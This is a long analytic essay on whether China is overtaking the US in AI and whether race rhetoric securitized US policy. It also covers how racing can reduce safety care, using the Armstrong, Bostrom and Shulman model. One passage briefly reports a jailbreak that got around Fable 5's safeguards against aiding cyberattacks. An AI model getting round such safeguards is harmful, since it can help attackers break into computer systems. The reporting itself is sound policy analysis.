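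Government testers have reached similar figures. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model, released in June, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a gap of about six months. NDTV reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found the leading Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

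The gap can look much smaller when measured in percentages. According to The Next Web (2026), Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the difference between the two countries' best models at 2.7 percent. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an October 2026 analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence in which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on one benchmark and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 on another index, 28 percent below the best American model's 65.

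CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 help explain how both can be true. The table compares GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model among the strongest in the world at the time.

| What the test measures | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| High-school competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| Fixing reported faults in software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 89.6 |
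| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on browser software (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 |

Both models score close to full marks in mathematics, so that test can't distinguish them. On the harder tests, the American model scores about twice as high or more. PortBench is also private, so no developer could have trained a model on its questions. An average that includes many easy, public tests will therefore make the two countries look nearly equal.

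Estimates of the gap in months also have problems. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the gap comes out too long or too short depending on whether one compares the Chinese model with the nearest American model above or below it. Release dates can also mislead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

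It is harder to say whether the gap is closing, which was the commission's main worry. The British figures suggest it narrowed between 2025 and 2026. CAISI saw it widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that independent measurements show it staying about the same and that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI does describe itself as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI, though such a body could be tempted to exaggerate either the American lead or the Chinese threat. The rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

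The evidence best supports a gap of roughly six to eight months that has fluctuated since 2023 without a clear trend. The gap in ability can grow even if the gap in months stays the same, because models improve more in seven months when progress is fast.

### Chips, money and the benefits of following

China is much further behind in computing power, although estimates of its share depend on which chips are counted. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the Chinese share at just over 5 percent, because it counts the chips Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025 and leaves out smuggled chips and those they rent abroad. A third Epoch AI count, of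 the world's big clusters of AI chips in May 2025, gave China 15 percent.

Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

The gap in private AI investment is similar. Investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, or about 23 to 1, according to Stanford figures reported by The Next Web. That comparison leaves out state funding, which the commissioners considered one of China's strengths. But the United States also leads in sales. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

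Chinese companies are closer behind American ones than one would expect, given that they have much less money and far fewer chips. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese companies win back half of that lead through distillation, which is training their own models on the answers of stronger ones. Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

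ChinaTalk compares the Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They can copy methods that American laboratories have already proved, and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. If this is right, a narrowing American lead is weaker evidence of a coming defeat than the commission thought, because copying helps a follower less as it catches up and not at all once it is in front. A Chinese company would need its own discoveries and many more chips to stay ahead. However, a close follower could take the lead for a while with just one good idea that its rivals lack.

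### Measures on which China does better

China does best in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. China's open-weight models are also popular in the United States. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, names Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase among the companies that use them. It also describes an experiment in which seven models each built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully, but Anthropic's model cost $48.99 to run, Kimi K3 cost $11.91 and a model from Alibaba cost $4.08. One San Francisco start-up cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model, although its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

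An American company can also compete on price, and OpenAI's cheap model built the same site for $4.35. But if leadership means supplying the AI that most of the world can afford, China has a much better claim to it than the gap between the best models suggests.

China leads in the number of research papers and patents, but MUFG says American ones are cited significantly more worldwide. On talent, Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian also doubts that China has the major advantage in data that Allison and Schmidt described. Only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese, so laboratories in both countries train their models largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

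Robotics and industry are the hardest areas to judge. Kahl thought that Chinese companies might lead in AI for factories and vehicles, and China's huge manufacturing sector gives them many places to use it. Counting industrial robots would not show which country leads, since many of them repeat fixed movements with little or no AI. A better measure would be how much AI increases output at comparable factories in both countries.

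In late 2026, the United States leads in the best models, chips and money, while China leads in open-weight models and research volume. Whether the commission's forecast is coming true depends on which of these measures one uses.

### How to score a forecast with a condition

The warning in the executive summary applied only "if current trends do not change". If the trends did change and the predicted outcome didn't happen, that wouldn't prove the warning wrong. It also wouldn't prove that the change prevented the outcome, which might not have happened anyway.

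Some important trends changed after March 2021. American investors put enormous sums into AI, and the US government restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. A continuing American lead therefore doesn't refute the commission. It also doesn't show that the warning was useful, since the United States might have stayed ahead without it. But one major obstacle to China's chip industry predated the report. According to 80,000 Hours, the American and Dutch governments have blocked the sale of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019. That block was one of the "current trends", so the condition that those trends continue failed only in part.

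The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60 percent more than it would without American controls. If 16 times the computing power corresponds to 13 months, as the Institute for Progress's figures suggest, each doubling corresponds to a little over three. An extra 60 percent is about two-thirds of a doubling, so without the controls China might be about two months closer to the United States. The AI Futures Project also says that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, a difference of two doublings, or about six and a half months.

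By this rough estimate, American spending has mattered about three times as much as the controls. Most of the money came from private companies pursuing profit, so it is hard to credit the commission with it. But the estimate assumes that Chinese companies would have spent the same amount without the controls. They might have spent a lot more if they had been free to buy the best chips, in which case the two-month figure understates the controls' effect.

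Chapter 9's claim that China had "a reasonable chance" of overtaking the United States is easier to score because it has no condition, but a single outcome is limited evidence about a probability. Suppose "a reasonable chance" means 35 percent and a skeptic in 2021 put the chance at 5 percent. If China has not overtaken the United States by 2031, the evidence favors the skeptic by only about one and a half to one, because the skeptic gave that result a probability of 95 percent and the commission gave it 65 percent. If China has overtaken, the evidence favors the commission by seven to one. Being right would therefore help the commission's record much more than being wrong would hurt it, as is usual with warnings about unlikely disasters.

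The strongest evidence for the commission would be a Chinese lead that lasts at least a year, on measures its supporters and skeptics choose now, while American spending and chip controls remain in place. A shorter lead would be weaker evidence because skeptics also expect some of those. The security company Recorded Future (2025), for example, judged that China was unlikely to gain a lasting lead over the United States on its own timetable, but that Chinese models might do better at times or in some sectors. The strongest evidence against the commission would be China still trailing in 2031 after Washington had dropped its controls and American investment had collapsed. If the controls remain and China is still seven months behind, both supporters and skeptics could claim to have been right.

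China's limited production of AI chips makes a lasting Chinese lead by 2031 look unlikely. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei hopes to make up for its less advanced factories by stacking circuits, but the first AI chip of this kind is not due until 2030. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion titled *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, sees "a very serious chance" that China will overtake the United States after 2030, when it may have mastered the most advanced chipmaking and American companies may be running short of electricity.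 If that happened in 2033, the commission's worry would have been justified even though its date was wrong.

### Was China determined to overtake?

China's 2017 plan to become the world's primary AI innovation center is the best evidence for the commission's second claim, because China would have to overtake the current leader to do so.

The AI Plus Initiative of 2025 and the five-year plan of March 2026 put more weight than the 2017 plan on spreading AI through the economy. But in written testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan said that the 2017 plan and AI Plus are both geared toward bringing AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services. The plans may therefore differ less than their headline goals suggest, and Americans who remember only the 2030 goal overlook much of the 2017 plan.

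A defender of the commission can accept all of this and still think the report was right about China. If great powers rise by spreading new technologies widely, as Ding argues, then a plan to put AI into every factory and hospital is also a plan to become the stronger power. Beijing has not withdrawn the 2030 goal, and a government may talk less about leadership once it sees that such talk alarms its rivals.

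On the other reading, China is pursuing ordinary industrial policy. It wants higher productivity and less dependence on foreign suppliers, and the 2030 goal was partly meant to spur local officials and companies to act. Qian thinks Americans often mistake China's ambitions for its achievements. People can similarly misread its intentions by treating a slogan as a strategy.

Beijing's handling of chip imports suggests that it puts self-sufficiency first. Chinese laboratories badly needed computing power, but when the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips in January 2026, Beijing told the laboratories to hold off to protect China's own chip industry, according to 80,000 Hours. If Beijing had cared above all about having the best model soon, it would have let them buy as many chips as they could. Putting self-sufficiency first doesn't make its intentions harmless, since a country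 that makes its own chips is much harder to restrain in a conflict, and a patient rival might accept a few years of delay to get there.

### Military aims

The Chinese armed forces are clearly interested in AI. Chan told Congress that China's military and security agencies had long wanted to use it for both defense and attack. It is less clear how much of the newest AI they use. A 2026 CNAS report, which Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) summarizes in Chinese, put China's AI 3 to 12 months behind America's. According to the report, leading Chinese models were already good enough to support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but their energy use and slow responses had kept the armed forces from deploying them widely.

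Distillation could help with both problems because it can produce a smaller model that needs less power and answers faster. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that Chinese researchers are studying it for that purpose. Such research is a better guide to military intentions than the 2017 plan, since researchers who shrink a model for military use presumably expect someone to use it in the field.

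This evidence supports the commission's claim that China wanted AI for military power, but it doesn't show that China wanted to lead the world in AI generally, since an army can gain a great deal from models that are several months old.

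## Did the report turn US AI policy into security policy?

The commission could have turned AI into a security matter even if it was wrong about China. According to securitization theory, this happens when someone with authority presents AI as a threat to survival, an audience accepts the claim, and exceptional measures follow. The commission is responsible only if officials acted because of its report, and they had many other reasons to worry about China.

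### How alarming was the claim?

The commissioners came close to a securitizing move. They had official standing, they gave the country about a decade to act, and Schmidt and Work wrote that it "must win". But as in 2019, they mostly feared losing a lead, which a country can survive. Transformer quotes their line that China's plans, resources and progress "should concern all Americans", which reads more like a warning about a serious long-term risk than a declaration of emergency.

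The commissioners' remedies were also mostly ordinary. They wanted Congress to pass laws and spend money, and Congress could have rejected all of it, whereas Hollande wanted emergency powers after the Paris attacks. The main exception was export controls, which the executive branch can tighten without a vote, but the US government had used those for decades.

Others later made much fuller securitizing moves. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told the new president in a full-page Washington Post advertisement that America "Must Win the AI War". If officials did come to see AI as a matter of survival, Aschenbrenner and Wang may have influenced them as much as the commission did.

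### What Congress and presidents accepted

Congress had asked the commissioners how to keep a technological advantage, so it was already receptive to their answer. Its approval is weak evidence that the report changed anyone's mind.

Some laws and programs show the commission's influence. The AI Now Institute, which compiled a timeline of the story of a US–China AI race, concludes that the story grew from "a sporadic talking point" into a position backed by institutions. It says that the commission and its successor, SCSP, paved the way for several bills to fund American technology, including the United States Innovation and Competition Act of 2021. That is the institute's judgment, and the bills had other supporters with other motives. The link is clearer for the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers shared computing power and data, because its planners cited the commission's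 report, although a government might want to provide universities with computing power even if it had no rival.

In July 2021, four months after the report, President Biden signed an executive order on competition that rejected the argument that the United States should tolerate monopolies at home in order to face foreign ones. Technology companies kept making security arguments against antitrust action. That September the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, published a paper on the national security dangers of new antitrust bills, and twelve former security officials signed a similar letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or otherwise linked to big technology companies. Biden's order suggests that Washington didn't accept every argument about China, but it didn't contradict the commission, which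 also disliked the concentration of the industry.

By 2025 both parties talked about AI as a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples, including a House Republican who spoke of "an arms race with China" and a Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both said they wanted to beat China. In his farewell address, Biden insisted that America, not China, had to lead the world in AI. According to Transformer, Axios reporters wrote that month that every background conversation with his senior officials had come back to China. Private remarks are better evidence of what officials believe than speeches are, but ChatGPT had been out for two years by then and may also have shaped their views.

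It is less clear what they thought followed from the rivalry. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She found that industry witnesses and senators shared three assumptions: AI would bring enormous benefits, nobody could stop it, and American companies promote the country's values and interests when they build it. She calls the third assumption "AI nationalism". Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that China wanted AI to reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and asked, in terms Schmidt and Work could have used, how to promote AI that strengthens "open markets, open societies, and democracy".

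The hearings fit the theory poorly in one respect. Under the theory, the state gains powers when an audience accepts a security threat, but several of Leach's witnesses cited national rivalry as a reason for the state to do less. The head of one AI company warned senators against China's "state-driven approach" to regulation, and Nvidia's chief scientist wanted them to weigh security concerns against preserving the American lead.

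Leach gives representative quotations but no counts, and she chose a subcommittee responsible for privacy and law, where talk of war is probably rarer than in the Armed Services Committee. She mentions the commission only for its plan to fund research infrastructure. Her study is good evidence that senators shared the commission's view of the rivalry, but it can't show where they got that view, and it doesn't show that they thought the nation's survival was in danger.

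### People and platforms

Transformer bases its account of the commission's influence on a 2026 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim of how technology companies have used the race story since 2017. Transformer's main example of the report's effect on personnel is Jason Matheny, one of the 15 commissioners, who joined the White House in 2021. Wired traced the key work on the October 2022 chip controls to several people, including Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, and in the White House science office.

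Of these three, only Matheny had served on the commission. He had also founded CSET and, before that, studied existential risk at Oxford, so he would have brought firm views on AI to the White House even if Congress had never created the commission. He left in July 2022, three months before the controls came out, to run the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The commission's ideas could have reached the White House through him, but his career is at least as good evidence for the influence of CSET.

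SCSP is a more plausible channel for the report's influence, since it had the commission's leaders and, as the AI Now Institute notes, the same stated goals. It looked to Cold War models, both NSC-68 and the Special Studies Project, which the Rockefeller family's foundation began in 1956. SCSP argued for "non-regulatory approaches to governance" but didn't clearly say what those were. It also gave officials a place to speak, as the commission had at its July 2021 summit, where Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called China America's pacing challenge in AI.

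The most revealing of these speeches came on 16 September 2022, when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, discussed export controls at an SCSP summit. He said that the United States used to try to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but now needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks later the government restricted chip sales to China. Sullivan's appearance at the summit suggests that the commission's network mattered, though he seems to have wanted a larger lead than the commission's own target of at least two generations.

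Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was blunter at a defense forum in California in December 2023. "We cannot let China get these chips. Period," she said, according to Zero Shot Press' *The Geopolitical Chessboard* (2026). She added that the United States was a couple of years ahead and would not let China catch up. Her remarks resemble the final report but do not depend on it, since anyone defending the chip controls would have said much the same. Still, a commerce secretary discussing chip sales with generals and defense contractors is a sign of securitization.

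### Four policies and the report's reasoning

The chip controls of 7 October 2022 are the most important policy that people trace to the commission. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls them a "decisive shift" because they directly targeted the computing power behind frontier AI. The government added further restrictions in 2023 and 2024. The Commerce Department justified the first round by saying that China used such chips for advanced weapons, faster military decisions and human rights abuses. The commissioners had the same worries, but they had recommended tighter controls mainly on chipmaking equipment, so the government went beyond their advice when it also restricted the chips.

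(Transformer says that the 2022 controls also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) dates controls on weights to a rule of January 2025.)

Whether the chip controls were exceptional is debatable. Officials stopped private companies from selling a class of commercial goods to the world's second-largest economy without a vote in Congress. But Congress had given the Commerce Department broad powers over exports in 2018, and officials published the rules and asked for comments. The controls were severe, but they were made through normal politics and were much less exceptional than Hollande's state of emergency.

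Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI is the closest match to the commission's reasoning. He told the security agencies to adopt AI faster and to treat skilled immigrants as a security priority. He also warned that losing the American lead would damage national security and democratic norms around the world. All of this is in the final report. However, the memorandum's more immediate origin was Biden's executive order on AI, which commissioned it a year earlier, when Washington was still reacting to ChatGPT.

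The following month the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like" program to reach AGI. Like Schmidt and Work, it believed that the first to arrive gains a lasting advantage. But the proposal resembles Aschenbrenner's essays, published five months earlier, much more closely than it resembles the work of Schmidt and Work's commission, which had set AGI aside and wrote that it did not want a state-directed economy. Schmidt himself opposed such a program in 2025.

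Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, uses the strongest language of the four. International Intrigue's *Ready, set, code* reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable". According to Kahl, the plan treats AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. In its introduction, Trump's advisers wrote that America had to win this contest as it had won the space race, a comparison the commissioners had rejected. The commissioners thought companies would lose to China if the government left them alone, while Trump's advisers mostly wanted to remove rules, build data centers quickly and sell American AI abroad. One argument carries over from the commissioners' report, that the country whose technology spreads furthest will set the world's standards. Schmidt had told the Senate something similar in 2021.

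Over these three years, the language moved further from the qualifications in the final report. The 756-page report gives reasons to avoid comparisons to either the Manhattan Project or the space race.

### What would have happened without the report?

The idea of an AI race with China had powerful backers before 2021. In 2017, according to a New Yorker account that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate in 2018 that limits on facial recognition would make Americans fall behind Chinese competitors. An Associated Press photographer captured his notes, which included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.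 In 2019 his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, said that nobody was going to break up China's technology companies. That same year, Defense Secretary Mark Esper urged American technology companies to work with the military because of China's ambitions.

Events after 2021 also influenced policy. ChatGPT's release helps explain why Biden's officials began to worry about AGI, but not the chip controls, which came a month before it. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the model showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, which Sacks said had held American companies back without regard to whether China would do the same.

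The table lists judgments about what would probably have happened if the commissioners had never published the final report. The judgments about chip controls and the memorandum are the least certain.

| Policy | Pressure that existed anyway | Likely course without the report |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource | A Stanford institute says it had the idea first | A slower start, perhaps with less money |
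| Subsidies for American chip factories | Congress authorized them in January 2021 | Much the same |
| Chip controls of 2022 | A block on the best chipmaking machines since 2019, and CSET's research | Similar controls, possibly later |
| Security memorandum of 2024 | ChatGPT and worry about AGI | A similar memorandum, perhaps with less about talent |
| Proposal for an AGI program | Aschenbrenner's essays and a separate hawkish commission | The same |
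| AI Action Plan of 2025 | DeepSeek and the technology industry's lobbying | The same |

The commissioners had been sending Congress proposals since 2019, before the final report, and lawmakers put some of them into the defense act that authorized the chip subsidies. If the commission had never existed, more of the table might be different than if only the final report were missing.

The report probably mattered more for its finished proposals than for its warnings about China. Many people were giving similar warnings in 2021, but very few had drafted legislation. Lawmakers and officials adopted only some of the commissioners' proposals. The commissioners wanted Pentagon spending on AI to rise fivefold, but its requests for AI rose only from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

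Samm Sacks told Transformer it is an "open secret" in Washington that anyone can get a proposal done by attaching the word China to it. That is an exaggeration, since the antitrust lobbyists had tried this in 2021 and Biden had already rejected the argument. If it is even half true, the commissioners were using a method already well known in Washington. Heeks and He suggest in their review that the securitization of AI largely drives the talk of an AI cold war, so the commissioners' language may have been as much a result of securitization as a cause of it.

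The government's files may contain better evidence than any list of people who changed jobs. An example would be a memo from 2021 or 2022 in which an official gives the report as the reason for a chip rule.

### Evidence that AI is not fully a security matter

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. The decision is hard to reconcile with a race for dominance, and it suggests that the Trump administration saw Chinese AI as a commercial problem at least as much as a military one.

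David Sacks defended the sale by arguing that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. By that reasoning, the sale helps the United States in the race. Phenomenal World (2025) suggests a commercial explanation. Two months before the announcement, it described how the consensus that put security above selling key technology to rivals was breaking down, partly because American technology companies could make little more money under the controls and were looking abroad. Both explanations may be true. Biden's officials had used the race to justify withholding chips and Trump's used it to justify selling them, so a politician's talk of a race reveals very little about what he will do. The United States still restricted chips more advanced than the H200, so security concerns continued to limit sales, though less than before.

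Guo and Zhang mapped official texts from 2023 to 2025, tracing the words closest to "safety" and counting how many other terms each term appeared near. In the American texts, "risk" had the most connections. On a second measure, which gives a term more weight if it is linked to other well-connected terms, "education", "employment" and "finance" came first. They conclude that the United States governs AI sector by sector, as a set of risks to manage, under what they call a "market-liberal" logic. The 49 terms they list for the United States do not include "China", "competition" or "exports".

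This result may be weaker evidence against securitization than it seems, because the choice of texts could explain it. The texts lean toward governing AI rather than defense, and the only American document the scholars name is Biden's 2023 executive order. The numbers are also small. "Finance" appears only six times in the American texts, so its high score may come from a few sentences that list sectors one after another. "Market" isn't among the 49 terms, so "market-liberal" is more the scholars' interpretation than something they counted.

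Still, their result is useful if read narrowly. When discussing AI in schools, hiring and banking, federal officials wrote about bias, privacy and risk, as they might have done if the US had no rival. But security came to dominate AI policy on chips, exports and the armed forces. A single verdict on "US AI policy" would hide this difference.

### The controls on Anthropic

The most exceptional measures came in June 2026, more than five years after the report, and the government aimed them at an American company. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He wrote of "global AI dominance" and of theft by "adversaries", but did not mention China. Most of the order concerns protecting American computer systems. Trump also told officials to design a voluntary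 framework through which companies could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified. Trump stated that nothing in that section authorized compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the order as the latest in a series on AI and cybersecurity, which makes it look fairly routine.

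Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei. He forbade Anthropic to give any foreigner access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a license. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

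Reporters who saw Lutnick's letter to Anthropic described its grounds differently. Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026) that officials feared the company's models could be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Bloomberg reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (The Straits Times) that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions beyond the laws he cited. The law firm Mayer Brown helps to explain the difference by describing the two legal powers he relied on. One lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers goods that might reach military intelligence services in a list of countries that includes China and Russia. The letter's legal connection to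 China is therefore through the second power, which applies to China as one of several listed countries. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given no details of its concern.

The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon found the jailbreak and that Amazon's chief executive told the government. The chief executive, Andrew Jassy, was one of the 15 commissioners, but he was acting as the head of a company that had found a problem, and nothing suggests that the final report influenced him. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official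 who blamed Anthropic's response to the warning. Anthropic said the jailbreak exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

Even without a foreign rival, a government would worry about an AI system that helps strangers break into computers. Fear of China may have made officials act faster, but it doesn't explain why the ban covered Canadians. Others suspected that officials were acting on a grudge, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

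By the standards of securitization theory, the measure was more exceptional than the chip controls. The Commerce Department had never used the first of the two powers. For years it had advised companies that remote access to software is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate such access. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that private letters of this kind are common for chip sales to China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. It applied to an American company's customers everywhere.

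However, one part of the theory was missing, because the claim had no audience to accept it. Lutnick sent a private letter, and the government did not publish it or try to persuade the public. One of Anthropic's customers sued. The government let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and ended the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

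The government remained interested in new models after that. In early August it reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* had already described a series of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. The administration had come to office promising to leave the industry alone, but it now had a large say in what companies released.

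The Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that the race story helps explain this change. Once people connect a technology with national security, the government has a reason to keep foreigners out and then to review and license what American companies make. The AI Now Institute has stressed the government support that companies get in return. The two accounts are compatible. Some executives have told Washington for years that their products will decide the contest with China, so it is unsurprising that Washington would want to inspect those products.

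A second article in Just Security, *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), offers a simpler explanation. It describes the June order as typical of how Trump governs, with wide discretion for the executive and little regard for ordinary procedure. On that account, the letter to Anthropic reflects the president's habits more than the race with China. If so, a successor who prefers ordinary rulemaking should drop the private letters and publish the framework. If the race is the cause, the next administration will probably keep sending private letters and keep the framework unpublished, whichever party wins.

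## Does race talk make AI development less careful?

Critics of race talk think people who fear losing to China will skip tests, oppose rules and release AI before it is ready. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic don't fit that pattern, since they took two of the world's most capable models off the market for about two weeks. Race talk can only have the effects critics fear if it influences developers, voters, lawmakers or Chinese officials, and the evidence is much better for some of these groups than for others.

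### How a race could reduce care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the danger. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance that its AI causes a disaster.

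Success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected value of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is s(1 − e). The follower therefore gains by undercutting the leader whenever s is greater than Δ/e. The leader knows this, so it sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

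| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.2 | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 1 |

In the middle row, with a lead of 0.2, if the leader kept its safety at 0.6, the follower could win with just under 0.4, which is better for it than the 0.3 it would expect from losing. So the leader has to cut its safety to 0.4. It still wins, as it does in every other case in the table, but the cut raises the chance of disaster.

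The commissioners' two main claims about China, that the lead is narrow and that the rival is hostile and authoritarian, correspond to a low Δ and a high e in this model. The model predicts the least care under those conditions. A narrow lead is risky in the model whether or not anyone mentions it, so the match doesn't make the commissioners responsible for the danger. Talk matters if it changes what people believe. With e at 0.5 or more, a leader who is ahead by 0.4 but thinks the lead is 0.2 will take half as much care as it would if it knew the true lead. Persuading people that a Chinese success would be a catastrophe raises e directly.

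The model also supports the commission's defenders, because a larger lead permits more care. Amodei and Aschenbrenner make roughly this argument when they say a comfortable lead would allow time for safety work. In the model, doubling the lead does as much good as halving the enmity. But the two may change together. If chip controls doubled both the American lead and the enmity, Δ/e would stay the same and safety would not improve.

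Both sides could do better with an agreement than by racing. With a lead of 0.2 and e at 0.5, racing gives the leader an expected value of 0.4 and the follower 0.2, while total safety on both sides would give them 1 and 0.5. But the follower could then cheat and win by dropping its safety to just under 0.8, so they would need some way to check on each other. If e is 1, the follower gets nothing from the agreement, because it considers the leader's success worthless however safe it is.

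Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk of disaster rises when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster when no team knows any capabilities, including its own, and 67 percent when every team knows everyone's. The second figure rises to 83 percent with five teams, and the actual contest includes several American companies as well as Chinese ones. A better estimate of the gap between the two countries could therefore increase the risk, although secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other.

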